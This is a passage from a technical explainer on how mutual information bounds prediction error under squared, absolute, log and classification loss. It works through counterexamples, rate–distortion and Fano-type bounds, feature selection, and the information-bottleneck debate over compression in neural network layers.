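The ceiling for the uniform target is too high when there is little information. With no information, the true R² is zero, but the formula gives a ceiling of 0.297. This is because the proof allows for Gaussian conditional densities, whereas the conditional density without information is uniform. If the input shows only which half of the interval Y is in, it provides exactly one bit. Y is then uniform over half the original length, with a quarter of the variance, so R² is 0.75, while the formula gives 0.824. The ceiling becomes accurate when the input is Y plus a little Gaussian noise, because nearly all the conditional densities are then close to Gaussian with the same variance.

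### The Gaussian formula fails for other targets

The formula 1 − exp(−2I) is a ceiling on R² only when the target is Gaussian, even though it can be computed for any target from the mutual information alone.

In the binary example, if the target is coded as −1 or +1, its variance is 1. With a report that is right 90% of the time, the target's conditional mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when the report reads +1 and −0.8 when it reads −1. The MMSE is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so R² is 0.64. The mutual information is 0.368 nats, for which the Gaussian formula would give a maximum R² of only 0.52. If the report were always right, it would carry one bit and R² would be 1, but the formula would allow only 0.75.

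This can also happen with a continuous target. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to Y gives it a density and cannot increase its mutual information with X. The best R² is then 0.634, still well above 0.52.

The same example, as a time series, gives a counterexample to a claim in the forecasting literature. Let a series take the values −1 and +1 and keep its current value at each step with probability 0.9. The current value is then a 90% reliable report of the next one, and earlier values add no further information about the next one. The autocovariance of the series, the average product of two values h steps apart, is 0.8^h. A Gaussian series has the same autocovariances if each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.36.

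The smallest squared error one step ahead is 0.36 for both series, but the mutual information between the past and the next value is 0.511 nats for the Gaussian series and only 0.368 for the two-valued one. Catt says that the Gaussian value is a lower bound for every process with the same autocovariances, but the two-valued series is a counterexample. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value would give the two-valued series a density, but the claim would still be false. The noisy series would have at most 0.368 nats of mutual information, while a Gaussian series with the same autocovariances as the noisy one would have at least 0.494.

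Catt's argument relies on the fact that a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance. This puts an upper limit on the entropy of the next value, both given the past and without it. Mutual information is the entropy without the past minus the entropy given the past, so a lower bound on mutual information also needs a lower bound on the entropy without the past. Catt's remark is therefore correct if the individual values of the process are Gaussian, since their entropy is then as large as their variance allows.

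*Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrected the same mistake in a 2004 paper by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. The earlier paper had looked for the joint distribution with the least mutual information for a given covariance matrix, but its solution was a saddle point, not a minimum. Foster and Grassberger showed that two variables can have a correlation close to 1 and almost no mutual information. In their example, X and Y both equal 1 with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise they are independent draws from a narrow Gaussian centered on zero. The correlation approaches 1 as the Gaussian gets narrower. But all the dependence comes from which of the two cases occurs, so the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of that choice, which is 0.056 nats for δ = 0.01. The value given by the Gaussian formula grows without limit as the correlation approaches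 1.

### The general floor

For a discrete target, the entropy-power bound is true but useless. As rounding gets finer, the number of bits needed to describe a continuous quantity grows without limit, while the number needed for a discrete target stays bounded. The discrete target's differential entropy is therefore in effect minus infinity, so its entropy power is zero and the bound guarantees only that the squared error is at least zero. A useful floor has to take account of the values the target can have.

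Rate–distortion theory provides a floor under squared error. Shannon developed it to find how many bits a description needs when some error is allowed. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(Y;Ŷ) among all random rules that produce a prediction Ŷ from the target Y itself with an average loss of at most D. A stricter limit on the loss never requires less information, so R(D) never increases with D. Its inverse, the distortion–rate function D(R), is the smallest average loss possible with R nats or bits of information.

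A real learner sees only X, so its prediction can have no more information about Y than X has. If its average loss is L, then

R(L) ≤ I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Y).

Inverting the function gives

average loss ≥ D(I(X;Y)).

IISc's *Lecture-26*, from the Indian Institute of Science, proves this for any loss function. For squared error and a Gaussian target of variance σ², D(R) is σ² exp(−2R), which is the floor already derived. For any other target with a density, the function lies between two curves:

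N(Y) exp(−2R) ≤ D(R) ≤ Var(Y) exp(−2R).

The upper curve shows why the Gaussian formula fails as a ceiling on R². Among targets with the same variance, a Gaussian is the hardest to predict from a given amount of information. For any other such target, some input with that much information allows a squared error at least as low as the lowest possible for the Gaussian.

For the binary target, let p be the conditional probability of the less likely value at a given input. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy, in bits, of a coin with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the smallest squared error is 4p(1 − p). Both rise from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0 to ½. The curve of uncertainty against error is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average uncertainty over all inputs is at most the height of the curve at the average error.

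In the binary example, the average uncertainty is 0.469 bits, and the curve reaches this height at a squared error of 0.36. So no input with 0.531 bits of information about a fair binary target can reduce the squared error below 0.36, and R² cannot exceed 0.64. The 90% report reaches this limit exactly. Pinsker's inequality, which bounded the gain in Brier score, gives a looser limit on R² of 0.74.

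Other losses have floors of the same kind. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* gives one for any norm of the error raised to a power of at least 1. For the absolute error of a single number, with information in nats, it is

E|Y − f(X)| ≥ exp(h(Y) − I(X;Y)) / (2e).

For a target Y uniform between 0 and 1 and an input that carries one bit of information about it, the floor on average absolute error is 0.092. An input that reveals which half of the interval Y is in leaves an average absolute error of 0.125.

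The argument also applies to training. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) treats the unknown parameters of the process that generated the data as the target, the training set as the input, and the excess loss from using the wrong parameters as the distortion. The floor is the excess loss at which the rate–distortion function equals the information the training set provides about the parameters. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) also measures distortion by excess risk, relative to the best decision possible when the parameters are known.

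### From an achieved error back to information

The entropy-power bound also works in reverse. If some learner has a mean squared error of M, the MMSE is at most M, so

h(Y|X) ≤ ½ ln(2πeM)

and

I(X;Y) ≥ h(Y) − ½ ln(2πeM) = ½ ln(N(Y)/M).

This bound holds for any learner, but a worse learner gives a weaker bound. If the target is Gaussian, the bound is −½ ln(1 − R²) nats, so an R² of 0.75 means that the input has at least one bit of information about the target. For a uniform target, the same R² shows only that the input has at least 0.745 bits, and an R² below 0.297 shows nothing because the bound is negative.

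The bound requires h(Y), or at least a lower limit on it. Assuming that a target whose distribution is unknown is Gaussian can make the bound too high. In the binary example, an R² of 0.64 would then imply at least 0.511 nats of information, when there are only 0.368.

Bowsher and Voliotis (2014), in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, avoid this problem by transforming the target so that it has a Gaussian distribution. A smooth one-to-one transformation can do this for any continuous target with a strictly increasing distribution function, and it leaves the mutual information unchanged. So −½ ln(1 − R²) is a valid lower bound on the mutual information if R² refers to the prediction of the transformed target. Predicting with the conditional mean gives a bound at least as high as using the correlation, because the conditional mean can follow a curved relationship. Bowsher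 and Voliotis estimate this bound by regression and use it to correct direct estimates of mutual information from small samples.

Foster and Grassberger instead replace the values of both quantities by their ranks, which makes both distributions uniform. The correlation between the ranks, the Spearman coefficient, gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A coefficient of 0.80 implies at least 0.47 nats, slightly less than the 0.51 that the same correlation would imply with Gaussian distributions. They compared the activity of one cancer-related gene with that of 12,599 others under 336 conditions. The estimated mutual information was above the bound for most pairs, and for some it was large even though the rank correlation was close to zero. Plots of two such pairs suggested that the data came from at least two populations of cells. A few estimates fell below the bound, which must be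 due to errors in the estimator because the true values cannot be that low.

For a target with several coordinates, the determinant of the error covariance can give a much stronger lower bound on mutual information than the average error does. Suppose a target has two independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and a learner predicts one with a squared error of 0.01 and the other no better than chance. The determinant is 0.01, so the mutual information is at least 2.30 nats. The average error is 0.505, which gives a bound of only 0.68 nats. Bowsher and Voliotis show that the bound from the determinant is always at least as high as the bound from the average error.

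Weinberger, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting*, use a looser version of this bound to explain why training on squared error can find informative features. Their method selects a few measurements, such as the activity of particular genes, from which a neural network can reconstruct all the others. They replace the logarithm of the determinant with the sum of the squared errors, so reducing the training loss raises a lower bound on mutual information. For a single Gaussian target with variance 1 and a mean squared error of 0.25, their version gives a lower bound of 0.375 nats, compared with 0.693 from the logarithmic version. Their bound also depends on the units of the target, although the mutual information does not.

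*Time-series Random Process Complexity Ranking Using a Bound on Conditional Differential Entropy* (Ayers, Hahnloser and colleagues, 2025) uses only the upper bound on h(Y|X), to measure how complex a time series is. The bound was first tested on simulated linear series with 32 coordinates, where the true conditional entropy is the entropy of the added noise. With more data, the bound computed from fitted linear predictions approached the true value. But with only 200 test points, even a predictor with the exact coefficients gave an estimate below the true entropy. This can happen because the bound holds for the true error covariance, and a small sample tends to underestimate the determinant of a large covariance matrix.

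In their second test, Ayers and colleagues generated artificial animal calls for ten "species" of increasing complexity and trained a neural network on each to predict the next moment of sound. The median upper bound on entropy rose with the intended complexity across all ten species. This is encouraging, but the bounds may not rank the true entropies correctly, because a network may come closer to the best possible prediction for one species than for another.

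They also suggest that a predictor has extracted all the available information once its errors in different coordinates are nearly uncorrelated. Fang and colleagues' equality condition is much stricter, because it requires the errors to be independent of the input. If the target's coordinates are independent, even a predictor that ignores the input has uncorrelated errors, however much information the input has about the target.

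## Does more mutual information always mean a better prediction?

More mutual information always means a better prediction under log loss, provided the learner makes the best possible use of its input, because the lowest expected log loss is H(Y) − I(X;Y). Under squared error or classification error, an input with more mutual information can lead to worse predictions than one with less.

### Information that does not reduce squared error

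Let Y be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be its absolute value, X = |Y|. The input determines everything about Y except its sign. Rounded to ten binary places, Y has about 12 bits of entropy, and knowing |Y| removes all but one of them. Finer rounding raises the entropy without limit, but knowing |Y| still leaves only one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between |Y| and Y is infinite.

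This input does not help reduce squared error. When |Y| is 2, Y is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so its conditional mean is 0, and the same holds for every other value of |Y|. The best prediction is therefore always 0, as it would be without any input, and R² is 0. Predicting |Y| would be right half the time and off by 2|Y| the other half, which gives a mean squared error of 2, twice that of predicting 0.

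An input lowers the best achievable squared error by the variance of the conditional mean of Y given that input. Information that doesn't change the conditional mean therefore doesn't lower the squared error, even though mutual information includes every change in the distribution of Y.

Finite amounts of information can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a learner can have one of two inputs:

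- The first sorts |Y| into four equally likely bins. The bin is a function of Y, so the mutual information is the entropy of the bin, ln 4 = 1.386 nats. The conditional mean is still 0 in every bin, so the best squared error is 1.
- The second is Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Here ρ² is 0.5, the mutual information is ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats, and the best squared error is 0.5.

The bins give four times as much information about Y as the noisy copy, but twice the squared error in predicting it. They are better under log loss, because they lower the best expected loss from 1.419 nats to 0.033, while the noisy copy lowers it only to 1.072. They are also better for predicting Y² under squared error. The variance of Y² is 2, and the best squared error is about 0.72 with the bins and 1.5 with the noisy copy.

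### Choosing features for regression

These reversals matter for feature selection, which means choosing a few inputs from many available measurements. Some methods train and test a model on every candidate set of features, which is slow and gives results that depend on the model. Filter methods instead score the candidates before training, often by their estimated mutual information with the target.

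Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Is mutual information adequate for feature selection in regression?*, work out when choosing features by mutual information gives the lowest squared error. They assume that the prediction errors have the same distribution at every input, either uniform, Laplacian (with a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian) or Gaussian. The mean squared error is then a constant times exp(2h(Y|X)), where the constant is 0.083 for uniform errors, 0.068 for Laplacian and 0.059 for Gaussian. If all the candidates leave errors of the same type, the one with the most mutual information also has the lowest squared error and the lowest absolute error.

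The guarantee fails if one candidate leaves uniform errors and another leaves Gaussian errors, because the constants differ. The candidate with uniform errors would need 0.18 nats more information to match the other's squared error.

Heavy tails can cause larger discrepancies. Frénay and colleagues consider errors with a Student distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but produces more outliers when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. At a conditional entropy of 0.1 nats, their parameters imply a mean squared error of 0.072 with 30 degrees of freedom, 0.078 with 5 and 0.216 with 2.3. A feature with 2.3 degrees of freedom could therefore have half a nat more information than one with 5 and still give a larger squared error. Frénay and colleagues regard 2.3 as extreme and expect such failures to matter little in practice unless the data contain many outliers.

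Their guarantee also fails if the size of the errors varies with the input, which is common in real data. Suppose one feature leaves Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 for every input. Another leaves Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 for half the inputs and 2 for the other half. The second feature has 0.46 nats more information, because entropy depends on the geometric mean of the two standard deviations. But its mean squared error is 2.02, compared with 1 for the first.

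Some evidence suggests that mutual information is still a useful guide to forecast accuracy. In Catt's study of more than 42,000 time series, mutual information estimated from the training data had rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.72 with later percentage errors for five of six sampling frequencies. These correlations compare different series, though, so they don't show how often the input with more mutual information gives the better forecast when two inputs are compared on the same series.

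### The exact link in Gaussian noise

For a target observed through Gaussian noise, there is an exact relation between mutual information and squared error. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, study the input

X = √s · Y + N,

where N is Gaussian noise of variance 1, independent of Y, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Let I(s) be the mutual information in nats and mmse(s) the minimum mean squared error. For every target with a finite variance, Gaussian or not,

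dI/ds = ½ mmse(s).

Their proof starts from very weak signals. When s is close to zero, the input has about ½ s Var(Y) nats of information about Y, whatever the shape of Y's distribution. For a tiny δ, one observation at ratio s + δ is as informative as two independent observations of the same target, one at s and one at δ. The second observation, being weak, adds about ½ δ times the variance of Y given the first. Averaged over the first observation, that conditional variance is mmse(s), so the added information is about ½ δ mmse(s). Dividing by δ gives the formula.

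This is easy to check for a Gaussian target of variance 1. The mutual information is ½ ln(1 + s) and the MMSE is 1/(1 + s), so the derivative of the mutual information with respect to s is half the MMSE.

Adding up the increments from zero gives

I(s) = ½ × (area under the MMSE curve from 0 to s).

So the mutual information at one noise level also depends on the errors at all higher noise levels. A single prediction problem has only one noise level, and the value of I there does not determine the error. The MMSE falls as s rises, so it can't exceed its average from 0 to s, which gives mmse(s) ≤ 2I(s)/s. Finding the MMSE exactly requires knowing how fast the information would grow if the noise were slightly weaker.

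Of two targets, the one with more mutual information can have the larger squared error. At s = 4, a Gaussian target with variance 1 has 0.805 nats of mutual information with the input and an MMSE of 0.2. A target that is −1 or +1 with equal probability also has variance 1, but it has only 0.633 nats and an MMSE of 0.069. Guo and colleagues point out that among all targets with the same variance, seen through the same noise, the Gaussian has both the most mutual information and the largest error.

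*Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2010) notes that for a discrete target, the total area under the curve is twice the entropy. So the area does not depend on which distinct numbers stand for the values. Recoding a fair binary target from ±1 to ±10 multiplies the error without input by 100, but the error then falls to any given fraction of its starting value at 1/100 of the original s, so the area remains 2 ln 2.

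The relation guarantees that, for a fixed target, if inputs differ only in the amount of Gaussian noise, the less noisy input has more information and a lower error. It doesn't guarantee this for the four bins, because they are not a noisy copy of Y. The relation also lets us bound information using a learner's squared error. If that error is known at every signal-to-noise ratio from 0 to s, half the area under the error curve is an upper bound on I(s), because no learner's error is below the MMSE.

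### Two bounds on classification error

A classifier choosing among M classes is most accurate when it picks the most probable class given its input. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives a lower bound on the classifier's error probability P, the share of cases it gets wrong.

Uncertainty about the class splits into two questions: whether the classifier's guess is right and, if it is wrong, which class is correct. Given the input, the uncertainty about the first question is on average at most

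b(P) = P log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) log₂(1/(1 − P)),

the entropy of a coin with probabilities P and 1 − P. The second question arises in a share P of cases and has at most M − 1 possible answers, so it adds at most P log₂(M − 1) bits. Therefore

H(Y|X) ≤ b(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

The smallest P that satisfies this inequality is the lower bound on the error. Since b(P) is at most 1 bit, there is also a simpler but weaker version,

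P ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂(M − 1),

which is useless for two classes because log₂ 1 is zero.

In the binary example, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits and the stronger inequality reduces to b(P) ≥ 0.469, which gives P ≥ 0.10. Someone who trusts the 90% report has an error of exactly 0.10.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave an upper bound for the best classifier. With entropy in bits,

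P ≤ ½ H(Y|X).

To prove the bound for two classes, let e be the probability of the less likely class at a given input, which is also the best classifier's error there. The curve b(e) is concave and equals 0 at e = 0 and 1 at e = ½, so it lies on or above the line 2e between those points. The uncertainty b(e) at each input is therefore at least twice the error, and averaging over inputs gives the bound. In the binary example, the bound is 0.469/2 = 0.234, more than twice the true error.

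An input reaches the upper bound if, for example, it shows the binary target exactly in some cases and is blank in the rest. A classifier makes no errors in the first group and is wrong half the time in the second.

| Input for a fair binary target | Mutual information (bits) | Lowest classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Report that is right 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0.100 |
| Target shown in 53.1% of cases, otherwise blank | 0.531 | 0.234 |
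| Target shown in 60% of cases, otherwise blank | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Target shown in 80% of cases, otherwise blank | 0.800 | 0.100 |

The input that is blank 40% of the time has more information than the 90% report, but its lowest achievable error rate is twice as high. It lets a classifier distinguish certain predictions from guesses, which helps under log loss but not when the classifier must always answer. If an error counted as a loss of 1 and declining to answer as a loss of 0.2, the average loss would be 0.08 with this input and 0.10 with the report.

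The first and last rows have the same error but different amounts of information. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (2018) starts from the general fact that the lowest possible error does not determine the mutual information.

The range of possible error rates is wider with many classes. For example, 1,024 equally likely classes have an entropy of 10 bits. If the input carries 5 bits of information about the class, Fano's inequality shows that the error rate is at least 0.403. The error rate equals this bound if the input indicates the correct class 59.7% of the time and a random wrong class otherwise. But if the input instead narrows the choice to 32 equally likely classes, which also takes 5 bits, the best classifier is wrong 31 times out of 32. The Hellman–Raviv upper bound is 2.5 here, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Feder and Merhav (1994) derived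 a tight upper bound, which is 31/32 in this case.

A low error does require a lot of information. *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints* (2020) states that if a learner predicts several independent fair binary targets with an average error rate of 10%, its input must have at least 0.531 bits of information per target on average.

### Choosing features for classification

*Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information* (Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen, 2013) describes a doctor who can perform only one of two tests to tell two equally common conditions apart. The first test is right about three quarters of the time, whichever result it gives. One result of the second test is almost conclusive, but fewer than one in five patients get it, and for the rest the test is wrong 38.5% of the time. The second test gives more information about the condition,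 0.217 bits against 0.167, but it is wrong more often overall, 31.4% of the time against 26.5%.

The two bounds show when such a reversal is impossible. If the Hellman–Raviv upper bound on one feature's error is below the Fano lower bound on another's, the first feature must have the lower error. This requires a large difference in information. To guarantee a lower error than the doctor's first test, another test would need more than 0.47 bits, nearly three times as much information as the first test provides.

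In experiments by Frénay and colleagues, the feature with more information rarely had the higher error. They generated a million random pairs of features for each of three artificial two-class problems, with features that had 2, 8 or 128 possible values. The feature with more information had the higher error in 0.6%, 4.6% and 3.8% of the pairs, respectively. In those pairs, the two features were usually close in both information and error, and the extra error was below 4.3 percentage points in 95% of cases for all three problems.

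They then selected features one at a time from real data sets. The feature with the most estimated information was not the one with the lowest estimated error in 7.8% of steps for handwritten digits, 2.4% for robot navigation and 0.2% for waveforms. Most of these failures came early, when few features had been selected, so they suggest trying all combinations of two or three features first or working backwards from the full set. The failure rates depend on the features being compared. In the artificial problems, both features of a pair came from the same random process, which would seldom pair a test that is always fairly good with one that is occasionally conclusive.

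### A limit for any loss between 0 and 1

Mutual information also limits how much an input can reduce other losses, as long as the loss has a known range. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as classification error does. Let a₀ be the best action without the input and a(x) the best action after seeing x.

Under the overall distribution p(y), a₀ is at least as good as any a(x). So replacing a₀ by a(x) there can't lower the expected loss, and the benefit of the input is at most the average over x of

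(expected loss of a(x) under p(y)) − (expected loss of a(x) under p(y|x)).

Both terms refer to the same action, so only the distributions differ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the difference is at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance, which we can write as T(x), at each input:

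T(x) ≤ √( D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y)) / 2 ),

with the divergence in nats. The average of these divergences over all inputs is I(X;Y). Since the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

reduction in expected loss ≤ E[T(X)] ≤ √(I(X;Y)/2).

In the binary example the limit is √(0.368/2) = 0.429, and the report reduces the classification error by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1.

*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) proves a more general version of the limit above, which it traces to a 2023 result by Györfi and colleagues. If Z is a degraded version of X, using Z instead of X raises the lowest expected loss by at most √((I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y))/2). The limit above is the case where Z is constant. The paper also covers some unbounded losses, provided very large losses are rare enough.

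A small amount of information can noticeably improve a prediction, because the limit on error reduction grows with the square root of the mutual information. A report that gives the correct value of a fair binary target 57% of the time has only 0.0098 nats of mutual information with the target, but using the report reduces the error rate by 7 percentage points, almost exactly the limit.

When mutual information is near zero, no method can materially improve on the marginal predictor if the loss has a fixed range. Catt concludes from inequalities of this kind that the same holds under any loss, but it does not hold for squared error in general. Suppose Y is 1,000 in one case out of a thousand and otherwise 0, and the input shows Y exactly. The mutual information is only 0.008 nats, because the outcome is nearly always the same. Yet the input reduces the squared error from 999 to zero, so R²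 rises from 0 to 1.

Catt also writes the bound on total variation distance as if √(I/2) applied at each input, but it applies only to the average over inputs. Suppose the target is a fair coin flip, and the input reveals it in 1% of cases and is blank in the rest. The mutual information is 0.01 bits, or 0.0069 nats, so √(I/2) is 0.059. When the input reveals the target, the probability of the correct value rises from 0.5 to 1, a distance of 0.5, which exceeds 0.059. The average distance is only 0.005, which is within the bound.

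A forecaster with very little information on average may therefore still have excellent information on a few occasions. Pinsker's inequality limits how many. The average squared distance is at most I/2, so the distance can be t or more for at most a fraction I/(2t²) of inputs. For a distance of 0.5 in this example, the limit is 1.4% of inputs, and the actual share is 1%.

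## What does the data processing inequality say about a learner's internal representation?

Most learners do not predict straight from their input. They first compute something else from it, such as the activations of a hidden layer or a memory of the text so far, and then predict from that intermediate result, the representation Z. By the data processing inequality, Z cannot have more information about the target than the input has:

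I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. The information that two quantities together have about Y is the information one of them has alone plus the information the other adds. Taking X and Z in both orders gives

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The learner computes Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing for someone who already has X, and I(Z;Y|X) is zero. This is true even if the computation uses random numbers, provided they are independent of X and Y. What remains is

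I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The inequality holds because conditional mutual information is never negative. The last term, I(X;Y|Z), is the information about Y that the representation loses. If this loss is zero, Z is a sufficient representation, and p(y|z) equals p(y|x) for every input that can occur. Catt concludes that feature extraction and dimensionality reduction cannot raise a forecaster's largest possible gain, and leave it unchanged only if the summary is sufficient.

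In a network where each layer computes its output from the layer before, information about Y cannot increase from one layer to the next. If a connection skips a layer, the representation at that depth includes whatever the connection carries.

A sufficient representation can be far smaller than the input. The conditional probabilities p(y|x) are sufficient, because a learner needs nothing else to make the best forecast. For a yes-or-no question, they are given by one number, even if the input is a photograph.

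### Lost information and misread information

Suppose the learner forecasts q(y|z) from its representation. Multiplying and dividing by p(y|z) inside the logarithm gives

log(p(y|x)/q(y|z)) = log(p(y|x)/p(y|z)) + log(p(y|z)/q(y|z)).

The average of the first term on the right is H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), which equals I(X;Y|Z). So the learner's KL gap splits exactly into two parts:

E[ D(p(Y|X)‖q(Y|Z)) ] = I(X;Y|Z) + E[ D(p(Y|Z)‖q(Y|Z)) ].

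The first part is the information the representation has discarded, which no later layer can restore. The second is the error in reading the representation. More training of the output layer could reduce it without changing Z.

For example, let the input be two independent fair bits, A and B. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The target Y is the XOR, except that noise flips it 10% of the time. The input therefore has 0.531 bits of information about Y, as in the binary example.

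| Representation | Forecast | Information lost (bits) | Reading error (bits) | KL gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit only | 50% on each value | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| XOR of the two bits | 90% on the XOR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| XOR of the two bits | 80% on the XOR | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| XOR, flipped 10% of the time in storage | 90% on the stored value | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.254 |

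Keeping only one bit loses all the information about the target, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. The XOR preserves all of that information in half the storage of the input. In the last row, the stored value agrees with the target 82% of the time, but the learner treats it as 90% reliable. This error adds to the gap, though noise in storage causes the larger part.

The example also shows a risk in choosing features one at a time. Each bit alone has zero information about Y, so a method that scored them separately would reject both.

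*Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (Shu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller that compresses each image into a few numbers and plans with those. Earlier methods trained the compression by predicting every pixel of the next image. Shu and colleagues instead consider predictors that judge how well a next image fits the current image and action, using only the compressed images and the action. They prove that the smallest KL gap of such a predictor is at most the mutual information that compression removes. They therefore train the compression to raise a lower bound on the information between successive representations, without predicting pixels. Their result is an inequality because they compress the target as well as the input. If only the input is compressed, the smallest gap is exactly I(X;Y|Z).

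### The same split for squared error

Let m(x) be the conditional mean of Y given the input, as before, and let r(z) be its conditional mean given the representation. For a learner that predicts f(z), the error is the sum of Y − m(X), m(X) − r(Z) and r(Z) − f(Z). The first difference averages to zero for every input, and the second averages to zero for every value of Z. All the products therefore average to zero too, which leaves

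E[(Y − f(Z))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(m(X) − r(Z))²] + E[(r(Z) − f(Z))²].

The three terms are the MMSE with the full input, the cost of the representation and the cost of misreading it.

In the Gaussian example, where the target Y has variance 1 and the noise has variance ⅓, suppose the learner keeps only the sign of X. The conditional mean of Y is then 0.691 when X is positive and −0.691 when it is negative. If the learner predicts 1 and −1 instead, its mean squared error is 0.250 + 0.273 + 0.095 = 0.618. The first term is the minimum error given X itself, the second comes from keeping only the sign, and the third comes from predicting the wrong values. Correcting the two predictions would remove the third term, but no prediction based on the sign alone can remove the second.

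The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, so a representation that preserves this mean can achieve the minimum error without being sufficient. This happens, for example, when it omits that some inputs leave more uncertainty than others.

### When the inequality constrains nothing

If the learner can recover X exactly from Z, no information is lost. X and Z are then functions of each other, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions and I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y).

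A layer can be very narrow and still have this property if its activations are real numbers. In the XOR example, a single unit that computes 0.3A + 0.5B takes a different value for each possible input (0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8), so it keeps all 0.531 bits of information about Y. Two inputs share a value only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, such as being equal, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of doing so.

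The XOR itself is still easier to use than this unit's output, because no single threshold on the output separates equal bits from different ones. This difference matters for learners with limited computation, but mutual information does not measure it.

Some operations merge inputs. The common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a single ReLU unit outputs zero for both −1 and −2. But a layer has many units, and it merges two inputs only if every unit gives the same output for both.

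### The dispute over compression in hidden layers

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks discard information as they learn. The dispute began with the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe its ideal as a representation with as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. In symbols, the principle selects the Z that minimises

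I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β sets the value of information about the target relative to the cost of information about the input.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed describing every layer of a deep network by these two quantities, and suggested that training drives the layers towards the ideal. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, estimated both quantities during training. Their networks had up to seven layers and learned a yes-or-no classification of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. They found that I(Z;Y) rose in a first phase, as the network fitted the data, and that I(X;Z) fell in a second, much longer phase.

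This seemed to explain why deep networks perform well on new data: after learning the labels, they forget irrelevant details. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested three claims of the theory:

- training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase;
- compression causes good performance on new data;
- compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a random sample of the data.

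They concluded that none of the three is true in general. Networks with the activation function tanh showed compression, but networks with ReLU did not, and the ReLU networks still performed well on new data. In the updated version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), they also reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random sampling. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the networks did compress that part, but while fitting the data rather than in a later phase. The networks' total information about the input could keep rising throughout training.

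A more basic problem with the measurements was that Z is a fixed function of X in a network without randomness. If the 4,096 patterns are equally likely and all produce different activations, I(X;Z) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. If the input is continuous, I(X;Z) is normally infinite. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that I(X;Z) cannot fall if it is constant or infinite.

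The measured fall came from binning. Researchers estimated mutual information by dividing the range of each activation into intervals and treating all values within an interval as equal. Tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs cluster near these limits, where different inputs share an interval. The binned information then falls even though the network still gives those inputs different outputs. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs need not cluster in this way.

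Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the question meaningful by adding noise to the activations, which keeps I(X;Z) finite. In some training runs of these noisy networks, I(X;Z) fell because the representations of inputs from the same class clustered so tightly that the noise made them hard to tell apart. They showed that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring the same clustering, so the geometry of the tanh networks' representations had changed without a loss of information. They also found evidence that compression may not cause good performance on new data.

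Later studies continued to disagree, largely because they used different estimators. In one analysis of VGG16, a large image network, the estimates violated the data processing inequality at one layer. The true values always satisfy the inequality, so the violation must be an estimation error.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided both infinite information and binning by studying networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. For such a layer, I(X;Z) is the entropy of its output pattern. This entropy is hard to estimate for wide layers. A sample of N inputs contains at most N different patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. For 1,000 samples of 20 fair coin flips, the true entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate is at most 9.97 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger judged 10,000 test images to be enough for layers of up to ten units.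 An earlier study of binary networks had used layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns.

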